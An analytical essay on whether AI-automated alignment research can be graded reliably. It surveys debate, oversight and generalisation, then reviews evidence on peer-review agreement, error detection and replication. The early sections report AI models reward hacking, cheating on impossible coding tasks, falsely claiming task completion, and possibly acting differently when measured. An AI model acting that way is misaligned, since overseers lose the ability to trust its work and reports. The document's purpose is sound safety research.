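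Some of these differences weaken the pessimists' case. Correlated errors are dangerous while hidden, but once someone discovers that an agent habitually makes a certain mistake, they can search for it in everything the agent has written. Agents can also rerun one another's experiments far more easily than people can. These checks mainly catch mistakes in the code or the data.

### Whether trial and error can correct the mistakes

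Later work corrects mistakes well in physics, where many hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where many published findings have failed to replicate. Bowkis and colleagues think most alignment research could be right at any given time, or most of it wrong, and that people might be unable to tell which.

They base the next step partly on Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note written for colleagues at the Institute. Griffin argues that researchers often have to trade off how direct their feedback is against how safe it is to get. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill someone, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not hold in people.

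Developers who want AI to make money can test it by asking it to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, and eventually a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but a developer could survive some failures even on the riskiest test. Alignment may have no comparable range of tests, because nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training. Developers could safely reward research that looks good to people instead, but they would again be relying on flawed grades. Griffin concludes that automated alignment research could fall behind research on AI capabilities even if alignment is solvable in principle.

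One reply is that weaker systems already provide feedback. Today's models misbehave, people notice, and developers change the training. One reader of Griffin's note added that progress has been rapid but continuous, and that the gaps between successive models have shrunk as releases have become more frequent. If that continues, each new agent should be only slightly harder to assess than the last.

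Irving accepts part of this. In the 80,000 Hours interview he says that researchers don't get "exactly one shot", because current models supply some important evidence. But he expects behaviour to change, perhaps suddenly, once people can no longer supervise AI systems. He also observes that developers have tried hard to stop reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, but that the models they release still do it. People have detected the reward hacking, so feedback exists, but the example also shows that detecting a fault can be much easier than removing it.

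The reply is strongest for the early agents. If the developer deploys Agent 1 because of an overoptimistic assessment, its behaviour may reveal the error while it is still too weak to do irreparable harm, and the developer can then improve the next assessment. The argument about missing feedback applies mainly to later agents, which might do too much damage before anyone could respond. But people will have to decide whether a good record with early agents is evidence about later ones, which is another judgement about how to interpret a proxy.

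### Two remedies and their open problems

If we can't rely on iteration, agents have to make the hard judgements well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues expect some benefit from choosing and training human judges more carefully, and from structured deliberation among experts. They don't think this will be enough, so they consider two more ambitious remedies.

A developer could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill generalises. Suppose the developer wants an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can reliably score such designs, so the developer trains the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because anyone can score those predictions. This might teach the agent what makes models behave as they do. But if the tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict bad tests. To find out whether the skill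 has carried over, somebody has to grade the agent's experimental designs, which people couldn't do reliably in the first place. The alternative is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether the skill will carry over, and researchers don't yet have one.

Models write well, though nobody has a formula for good writing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing fairly reliably even without one, so the models probably learned from feedback on writing itself and on similar tasks. Their success at writing therefore gives little support to some people's expectation that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will produce good judgement elsewhere, at least on tasks where the feedback is systematically wrong.

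Irving distrusts generalisation partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a chatbot at DeepMind, in about 2022. His team had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers remained acceptable, but it readily wrote racist poems. An anecdote about one early model is weak evidence about current systems, and Irving agrees that generalisation may improve as models do. He describes recent experiments in which training on good behaviour generalised in good ways. But he objects to relying on generalisation when nobody can predict whether the results will be good or bad.

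The other remedy is scalable oversight, which often works by breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge. In the original theory of debate, the parts form a deductive argument. If every step holds, the conclusion follows, so the judge needs to check only a step that the debaters dispute. A safety assessment is harder to divide this way. One part might be to judge how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to the next agent, and experts could disagree about this. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each part correctly. Breaking up the question is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how far this is true of alignment research.

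Even correct answers to the parts would have to be combined. Each answer is a probability, and the right way to combine them depends on how their errors are linked. The second of the two hard judgements therefore still has to be made at the end, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no satisfactory method for making it. Irving adds the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater wins with a long, false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Researchers first encountered this when they had people debate physics problems.

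One of their proposals is for an agent to replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies, designed to preserve what the papers taught, that people could examine much more closely. A second agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would determine the score. But because the score rewards faithfulness to the original papers, an error they all share could carry over into the new studies.

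Irving and Pfau are still pursuing automation despite these problems. They have since helped to start Resolution, a non-profit that plans to invest heavily in it and to combine experiments with mathematical theory. A mistaken idea would have to survive attempts both to prove it and to test it. The founders expect their theories to describe only simplified versions of AI, so even a formal proof would leave some doubt. They write that they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if none of the AIs is scheming.

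### Replies from critics

Several readers challenged the paper when its authors published a summary online. One thought it overstated the danger of false confidence, because people don't treat delegated work as if it were their own. This reader expected people to notice that some AI research is bad, fail to work out which, and give all of it less weight. Millions of AI papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. On this view, automation mostly wastes effort and leaves developers uncertain rather than wrongly reassured.

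This is a plausible account of how cautious readers behave, but it holds only if they discount the evidence as a whole. Giving each paper less weight won't help much if an assessment then adds up thousands of them as though they were independent. The critic also expects people to stay closer to their earlier beliefs. If they do, a developer that already believed its next system was safe might deploy it despite learning very little from the research.

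Another reader, who works on testing physical systems such as robots, thought the paper overstates how much of the problem is beyond supervision. Engineers in that field can measure whether they have tested a system in the relevant situations and whether it behaved acceptably in each, and they have methods for finding situations they overlooked. This would turn part of one large judgement into many smaller ones. The same reader conceded that these methods don't help with combining linked evidence or deciding whether a proxy is relevant to alignment. They also work poorly on a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

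A third reader thought the problem was worse than the paper implies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of loans using estimates of how likely the loans were to fail together, based on years when house prices had only risen. Each calculation looked sound, but the banks' combined position was disastrous once prices fell. The reader doubted that a better way of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question where it came from. In aviation, it took researchers from outside engineering to explain why aircraft were flying into the ground while their autopilots worked as specified. If these cases are a guide, an assessment needs critics who don't share its framework, and agents descended from the same model may be poor candidates.

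People working without AI would face many of the same difficulties. Another reader of Griffin's note remarked that alignment research without a measurable goal is hard for humans too. Bowkis and colleagues agree, so their claim that automation makes things worse depends on the five reasons. Pfau's point about independent groups may also be weaker here than in older sciences, since alignment is a small field where many people know one another's work and may share assumptions. But if human research turned out to be equally unreliable, automated research would be no safer to rely on. Returning the work to people would then not be a remedy, and a developer would need a wide margin of safety whoever had done the research.

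### Which premises have data behind them

The claim that agents produce misleading work is well supported. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such tasks in 29% of samples. They also cite persuasive but false mathematical proofs. But the testers knew the coding tasks were impossible, so they could recognise a claim of success as false. The figures measure how often models misbehave under those conditions, not how often a reviewer would be fooled.

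There is also historical evidence that whole fields can misjudge a question, though a few famous cases can't show how often this happens. Of the five reasons, optimisation pressure has the strongest support, because systems trained against an imperfect score have repeatedly learned to exploit it. The file-name example of an alien mistake is hypothetical. The claims that some arguments will be beyond human understanding and that feedback will come too late are predictions about future systems. The conclusion that these problems could lead to a catastrophically mistaken assessment rests on argument, and nobody has measured how likely that outcome is.

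A direct test would compare how often reviewers miss serious errors in alignment research by people and by AI. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning and see whether they catch the flaws. Its author now thinks the original plan mostly doesn't work, though a similar one might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. They also suggest giving agents real research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. The researchers' work on those problems could be especially informative, because it may include errors of judgement that nobody planted and that the researchers discovered only later.

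## Do reviewers of the same work agree?

The most direct evidence comes from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, whose organisers have twice run an experiment in which two separate committees put the same random sample of papers through the full review process. Many alignment experiments are machine-learning experiments, so these reviewers were judging similar work. Studies of journals and research funders go back much further, but they mostly compare individual reviewers rather than whole committees.

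### The 2014 experiment

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back at the experiment they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two committees, which judged those papers independently. At least three reviewers read each paper. An area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, then settled the decision with the programme chairs. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees decided as follows:

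| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

They split on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% of the papers and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%. If each had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed to accept 0.259 × 0.265 of the papers and to reject 0.741 × 0.735, which comes to 61.3%. They actually agreed on 74.1%, so

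$$\kappa = \frac{0.741 - 0.613}{1 - 0.613} \approx 0.33$$

The committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. This was roughly what entrants in an online prediction contest had expected. Their median forecast was that the committees would disagree on around 30% of papers.

People were more surprised by how little the two lists of accepted papers overlapped. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. A rerun with new reviewers would therefore have replaced about half of the conference's papers, while a random draw would have replaced about three quarters. The estimate is imprecise because each committee accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would have been accepted again in a rerun.

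### The 2021 repeat

By 2021 NeurIPS was receiving more than five times as many papers, and many researchers complained that its reviewing had become noisier. That year's programme chairs repeated the experiment, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* This time they used 882 papers and didn't tell the committees that any paper had a duplicate.

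The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, which gives the 77% agreement that Leike cites. Kappa, calculated as before, is about 0.34. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. Reviewing at NeurIPS was therefore about as consistent as it had been seven years earlier.

Two features of the experiment may have distorted these figures slightly. The 882 papers include 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreements. Both committees would probably have rejected most of them, but without them the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. Some authors also put more effort into answering the more favorable set of reviews, which may have increased disagreement between the committees.

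Beygelzimer and colleagues then worked out how the results would have changed if the conference had accepted more or fewer papers. They used the area chairs' notes on which decisions could go the other way, and the committees' choices of papers for a talk or a "spotlight".

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would turn down | The same, if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
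| 3.1% (talks and spotlights only) | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (actual rate) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

At the actual acceptance rate, the committees did 35% better than chance. Accepting more papers would leave that figure unchanged, but accepting only the most honoured papers would reduce it to 8%. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for this group, with only three in common. The chairs also considered how broadly interesting a paper was, so choosing these papers may be more subjective than scoring them. Even so, the result is a problem for Leike's suggestion of filtering what automated researchers find, because a very strict filter would rely on the kind of choice that these committees made least consistently.

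The organisers later showed chairs of the split papers what the other committee had written and asked them to explain the difference. They got answers for 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. The chair stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

In some of the remaining splits, the committees disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how serious its limitations were. In others, one committee had found a problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so another panel may not agree even with a unanimous decision.

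### An estimate from nine years of public reviews

These experiments take a lot of extra work, and the 2021 one added about 10% to the reviewers' workload. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tries to get the same information from the public reviews of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, using 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025.

Huang first estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the papers themselves. The statistical model assumes that each paper has an underlying quality and that each reviewer perceives this quality plus a random error. The reviewer then reports the point on the scoring scale that covers the perceived value. ICLR changed its scale several times, so Huang fits the boundaries between points separately for each year. If the random error has a variance of 1 and quality varies among papers with variance σ², the share of the variation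 that comes from the papers is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}$$

This share ranged from 0.38 in 2021 to 0.58 in 2017. Huang then fits a second model to predict ICLR's decisions from the average and spread of a paper's scores. A simulation gives each paper two fresh sets of scores and turns each set into a decision. With ICLR's typical number of reviewers for each year, the two simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. Huang finds no robust trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold.

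To test the method, Huang compared it with the NeurIPS experiment of 2021, leaving out withdrawn papers. The real committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, while simulated committees of four reviewers disagreed on 21.9%. One possible reason is that ICLR publishes scores after reviewers have discussed a paper. If discussion brings their scores closer together, the model wrongly attributes the resulting agreement to the paper's quality. Another possible reason is that chairs' decisions are partly random, and adding this randomness to the simulation raised disagreement to 25.7%. The ICLR estimates may therefore be somewhat too low.

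The comparison is also better at ruling out very consistent reviewers than very noisy ones. When Huang set ρ to 0.7, simulated disagreement fell to 11.5%, far below the real figure. Setting it to 0.2 gave 25.6%, which fits the NeurIPS result well. Huang used the correlation between the real committees' average scores to calculate that the papers account for only about 26% to 32% of the variation in a single reviewer's scores.

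### Journals and research funders

Agreement is also low outside machine learning. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing that covered 19,443 manuscripts. Kappa averaged 0.17 in the studies that measured it. Other studies measured the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between manuscripts, and it averaged 0.34. These figures measure agreement between single reviewers, so they should be lower than the NeurIPS kappa, which measures agreement between whole committees.

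The true level of agreement may be lower still. Studies that covered more manuscripts reported less agreement, probably because small studies that found little agreement often went unpublished. Bornmann and colleagues found no evidence that reviewers agreed more in the natural sciences than in the social sciences, or that hiding the authors' names affected agreement.

Graders of alignment research will sometimes have to judge plans instead of finished work, as grant reviewers do, for example when they decide which experiments an automated researcher should run. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health and studied how 43 reviewers judged 25 real applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality. The outcome appeared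 to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) gives coefficients from earlier work by the same group, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but can handle numerical scores and any number of reviewers. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before they met. After panels discussed the applications, it rose to 0.67 among members of the same panel, but between panels it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Discussion helped each panel reach a consensus but did not lead different panels to the same one.

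The applications in these studies were unusually alike in quality. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that all of them had won funding, some immediately and others after revision. The reviewers therefore had to separate excellent proposals from good ones, which would tend to keep alpha low. The results don't show whether they could have recognised a poor proposal.

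Larger studies of ordinary grant reviewing find somewhat more agreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) found a similar value of 0.26 across 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund.

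One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a 2015 study of European research grants, which found very high agreement among experts, even in their independent assessments. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. Similarly, among the four Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores were closest together at the Foundation Dam, but its intraclass correlation was the lowest because most applications received similar scores.

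### Careless reviewers or different priorities

If reviewers disagree mainly because they are careless, they could agree more by taking more time, and there is some evidence for this. In 2021, some NeurIPS committees missed errors that others found. In 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were slightly shorter, less confident and more generous than the rest, although Cortes and Lawrence had too few duplicated papers to tell whether late reviews made the committees less consistent. Hesselberg and colleagues found that Norwegian reviewers who were responsible for reviewing more thoroughly disagreed with one another about 6% less than ordinary panel members.

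These effects are small, and other evidence suggests that carelessness isn't the main cause of disagreement. Agreement at NeurIPS hardly changed between 2014 and 2021, although machine-learning conferences grew rapidly and organisers recruited thousands of extra reviewers. If carelessness were the main cause, that growth should have reduced agreement. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, also found no consistent decline in the quality of reviews at NeurIPS, ICLR and a third venue. They measured how much reviews contained, how specific their requests were and how closely they referred to the paper, but not whether the criticisms were correct. Review quality could also have been poor throughout the period.

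Knowing more about the subject doesn't seem to produce agreement either. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Funders may have sent specialists the most difficult applications, so this doesn't prove that expertise causes disagreement. Authors presumably know their own work well, but in a companion survey to the 2021 experiment, people who had written several papers together disagreed about which paper was better roughly a third of the time.

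The other explanation is that reviewers see much the same merits and faults but weigh them differently. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) favour this explanation in their summary of earlier research in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*. They say that reviewers who follow the same guidelines still differ in how much they value originality, feasibility, potential impact and the applicant's record. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that the NIH reviewers were individually consistent but differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses they found into a score.

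Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of the variation comes from each source. They treated the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here *f* is the part of the paper's score that all its reviewers share, *b* is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and *ε* is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Differences in harshness accounted for only about 9% of the variation, and shared judgement and individual opinion each accounted for about half of the rest. Harshness also mattered little in the Norwegian data, where correcting every reviewer's scores for harshness or generosity would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%.

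These results rule out harshness as the main problem, but they can't fully separate priorities from carelessness. The last part of the score includes both a reviewer's considered view that a paper is unoriginal and the effect of misreading a proof. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask the same reviewers to judge the same papers again after forgetting their first verdicts. Reviewers with a stable preference would give the same score twice, while those who had a lapse of attention often wouldn't. On present evidence, different priorities probably explain more of the disagreement, but nobody has measured the proportions.

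How a developer should respond to low agreement depends on its cause. Disagreements that come from carelessness are mistakes, but if reviewers have different priorities, forcing them to agree could discard useful information. Bornmann and colleagues cite the view that very high agreement is a bad sign, because it suggests that an editor has chosen reviewers who are too alike. Cortes and Lawrence argue that when errors are unavoidable, it may be better for committees to make different ones, so that the same kind of paper doesn't lose out every time.

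### Weak papers and strong papers

In 2021, a second NeurIPS committee upheld about 85% of rejections but only 49% of acceptances. At first sight, this is strong evidence that reviewers agree about clearly bad work even if they can't agree about what is best.

That comparison is misleading because rejections were much more common. Each committee rejected about 77% of papers, so a committee choosing at random at that rate would have agreed with 77% of the other's rejections and 23% of its acceptances. In both cases, the real committees were about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The same problem affects *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, a 2016 study in which pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The reviewers' scores differed more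 for the poorer applications, though, partly because those scores covered a wider range.

The NeurIPS results at different acceptance rates are more informative. The committees' advantage over chance held steady when the acceptance threshold was lowered and shrank when it was raised. Any noisy scoring system would produce some of that drop when very few papers can pass, and the lowest figure depends on only three papers that both committees accepted. But about three in ten disagreements did involve a paper that at least one area chair considered borderline. The disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if decisions that a chair had marked as able to go either way count as agreements.

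In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other researchers had cited the papers submitted in 2014. They analysed accepted and rejected papers separately, because appearing at the conference may itself attract citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

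The first half of that conclusion seems too strong. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The result for accepted papers may also understate the reviewers' ability, since those papers had all passed the same bar and their scores covered a limited range. Citations measure influence, not correctness, and the main score wasn't designed to predict influence. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about likely impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations for accepted papers. The correlation was higher for their confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25, perhaps because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations.

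The pattern isn't universal. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a 2013 study of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, found that reviewers agreed substantially about which papers to accept but not about which to reject. It also argues that Cohen's kappa has made peer review look worse than it is, and prefers measures such as Gwet's. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that reviewers struggle to pick out the very best work, and weaker evidence that they reliably recognise bad work.

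### What limited places do to a verdict

A conference that accepts about a quarter of its submissions must often choose between papers of very similar quality. Two committees with almost the same opinion of a paper might decide differently because one ranked it just above the cutoff and the other just below. A rejection can therefore mean that the paper is wrong, or only that the committee preferred others. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 published elsewhere.

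Most of the splits in the 2021 experiment were about whether a paper was good enough for NeurIPS, not whether its main result was wrong. The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. The organisers rejected only four of the 203 split papers for this reason. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers.

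A developer deciding whether to rely on a safety result mainly needs to know whether it is right. Reviewers might agree much more about that than about which papers to accept, but we can't tell from the NeurIPS figures. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention reviewing for technical correctness alone, as the journal *PLOS One* does. Cortes and Lawrence suggest separate scores for rigour, clarity, originality and significance, which would also reveal where reviewers disagree.

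Other uses of a grade would still require choosing a limited number of papers or ideas. If automated researchers produce thousands of papers, people will have time to read only a few closely, and computing power will limit how many ideas anyone can test. Choosing among these papers and ideas would resemble selecting papers for a conference, with similar disagreements about those near the cutoff.

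The small number of fatal flaws found also does not mean that there were few serious errors. A committee could reject a paper for a flaw only if somebody noticed it. If both committees missed an error and accepted the paper, the experiment counted that as agreement.

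## Do reviewers catch errors and favour work that holds up?

The NeurIPS experiments couldn't count the errors that both committees missed. Counting those requires knowing where the errors are, so a few medical journals have planted mistakes in papers and sent the papers to their own reviewers. Researchers have also repeated published studies to see whether the findings hold up. Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine and the social sciences, but it bears on whether reviewers' judgments are valid, which agreement between graders can't establish.

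### Papers with planted errors

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this number. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, sent an invented drug trial with ten major errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of them, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

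The *BMJ* ran a larger trial, which Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) describe in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials, then sent the reports one at a time to about 600 reviewers. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), shows that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper and did about as well on the other two. They were best at noticing biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns participants to groups, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject a paper had spotted it. Reviewers did worst on errors about the study's context.

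These counts probably understate what reviewers can detect, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper may stop looking. Times Higher Education printed a letter from a reviewer who had unknowingly taken part in one of the *BMJ*'s experiments. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more.

Reviewers can also reach the right verdict without finding every error. In the *BMJ* trial, untrained reviewers found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, but 76% of them recommended rejection, the appropriate decision. However, the papers were much worse than those the journal usually sends out for review. When a paper has one serious error, a reviewer has only that error to notice, and *BMJ* reviewers noticed any given major error in the first paper about 29% of the time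 on average. At that rate, at least one of three independent reviewers would catch the error 64% of the time. Real panels probably do worse, because reviewers tend to notice and overlook the same errors.

*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) tested how well readers find mistakes that nobody had planted. It used a published report of a heart treatment containing 39 discrepancies, meaning statements that can't both be true. In one table, for instance, a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 appears as a change of −29.3. Cole and colleagues asked 260 people to search the report's tables and figures for discrepancies. On average the readers missed 95% of them, and 62% of readers found none. Half the readers were medical students, but the typical reader who wasn't a student also found none.

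Pooling the readers' answers would have helped to find some of the discrepancies. Together, the readers even found two that Cole and colleagues had overlooked. But 82% of readers missed the most obvious discrepancy, and none of the 260 noticed that the figures implied a patient with an impossible negative score on a heart failure scale. A larger panel of similar people might well have missed that too.

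### What sways reviewers, and what helps them

How many errors reviewers catch depends partly on what the paper concludes. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* summarises a 2010 trial in which Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of an invented paper with identical methods sections. The treatment made a difference in only one version. Both versions contained five subtle planted errors, according to Science News' *Journal bias*. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version with no difference and 0.41 in the positive version. They also rated the methods higher in the positive version, at 8.24 against 7.53.

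The names on a paper can have a similar effect. HealthDay (2016) reports a trial in which reviewers judged a paper supposedly written by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The paper contained five subtle errors, and reviewers who could see the names were more likely to accept it. Adding more reviewers wouldn't remove either bias.

Short training helps reviewers find slightly more errors for a while. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who attended a one-day workshop then found 2.96 of the nine major errors in the next paper on average, and those who worked through a package at home found 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, about six months later, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error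 detection. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* notes that academic rank and formal research training don't predict who will review well, so choosing better reviewers is also hard.

Asking reviewers a narrower question seems more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial each took an online course and used a checklist to judge one manuscript. The checklist covered nine points, such as whether the authors had changed their main outcome after the trial began. On average, the novices judged 6.39 of the nine points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. But the checklist made much of the task clear-cut. The novices checked whether a report contained the right information, and a complete report can still describe a badly designed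 study.

### How often published findings replicate

A paper's conclusion can be correct despite errors in the paper, or wrong even when a reader can't see any. Replication, which means testing the same claim on new data, checks the conclusion more directly than looking for errors does.

The best-known project, the Open Science Collaboration's *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% reported a statistically significant result, which conventionally means one with less than a 5% chance of arising if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications did. On average, the replications found effects about half as large as the original ones.

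Published findings in laboratory biology have held up no better. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers but completed only 50 from 23 papers, partly because the papers left out details the replicators needed. In its 2021 results, 40% of the original positive effects replicated on at least three of five criteria, and the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller than in the original experiments.

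The newest large project is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The papers covered six disciplines, including economics and education. For 49.3% of them, the replication found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. About 40% showed no significant effect, and about 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

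Small samples explain few of these failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported. But the replicators could attempt only studies for which they had the money, expertise and access, so the 164 papers aren't a random sample of the literature.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, which gave anything from 28.6% to 74.8%. Four of them show why the range is so wide:

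| Criterion of success | Share of papers that met it |
|---|---|
| The original and new data together still show an effect | 74.8% |
| The replication is significant, with the same pattern | 49.3% |
| The new estimate falls within the original study's 95% confidence interval | 38.6% |
| The original estimate falls within the replication's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

Suppose a study of 50 people finds a correlation of 0.40, and a replication with 500 people finds 0.15. The replication succeeds by the usual criterion, because with 500 people a correlation of 0.15 is statistically significant. It also succeeds if the new estimate only has to fall inside the original study's confidence interval, which is so wide, from 0.14 to 0.61, that it just includes 0.15. But it fails if the original estimate has to fall inside the replication's interval, because that runs only from 0.06 to 0.23, which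 shows that 0.40 was much too high.

The criterion at the top of the table is the most lenient because it counts the original evidence again, and the original studies were in the sample because they had positive results. The two interval criteria are oddly strict because they treat an effect much larger than the original as a failure. None of the four suits every purpose. A psychologist may want to know whether an effect exists at all, but someone relying on a safety technique also needs to know how large its effect is, because a technique that works far less well than reported might offer too little protection.

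*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested criteria for replication success on simulated studies resembling those in SCORE and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm conclusion. Methods that combine the two and correct for bias in the original detected an effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of SCORE's pairs of studies, depending on the method. Many of the findings that failed to replicate may therefore reflect real but small effects.

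### Whether review improves the odds

These results show that reviewers accept a lot of work that doesn't hold up, at least as published. They don't show whether reviewers favour work that does, because none of these projects tried to replicate papers that the same journals had rejected. If only a quarter of the rejected findings would have replicated, a rate of one half among the published ones would mean that reviewers had selected well.

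*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci and colleagues, 2025) reports 29 well-powered replications of claims from papers posted online during the pandemic, before peer review. About 65% replicated, compared with 49% of SCORE's journal papers. The comparison is loose, because the preprints covered different topics and, with so few claims, their true replication rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 47% and 80%. It gives no support to the idea that reviewed findings are much more likely to replicate than unreviewed ones, but it isn't evidence that review does harm either.

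Reviewers also skip some checks that require little judgement. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the rest of SCORE. Of 600 papers, only 24% had data available. Researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74% and exactly the same result for 54%. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each chose a reasonable way to answer the original question with the same data. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, reached the opposite conclusion 2% of the time, and otherwise found no effect or got inconclusive results.

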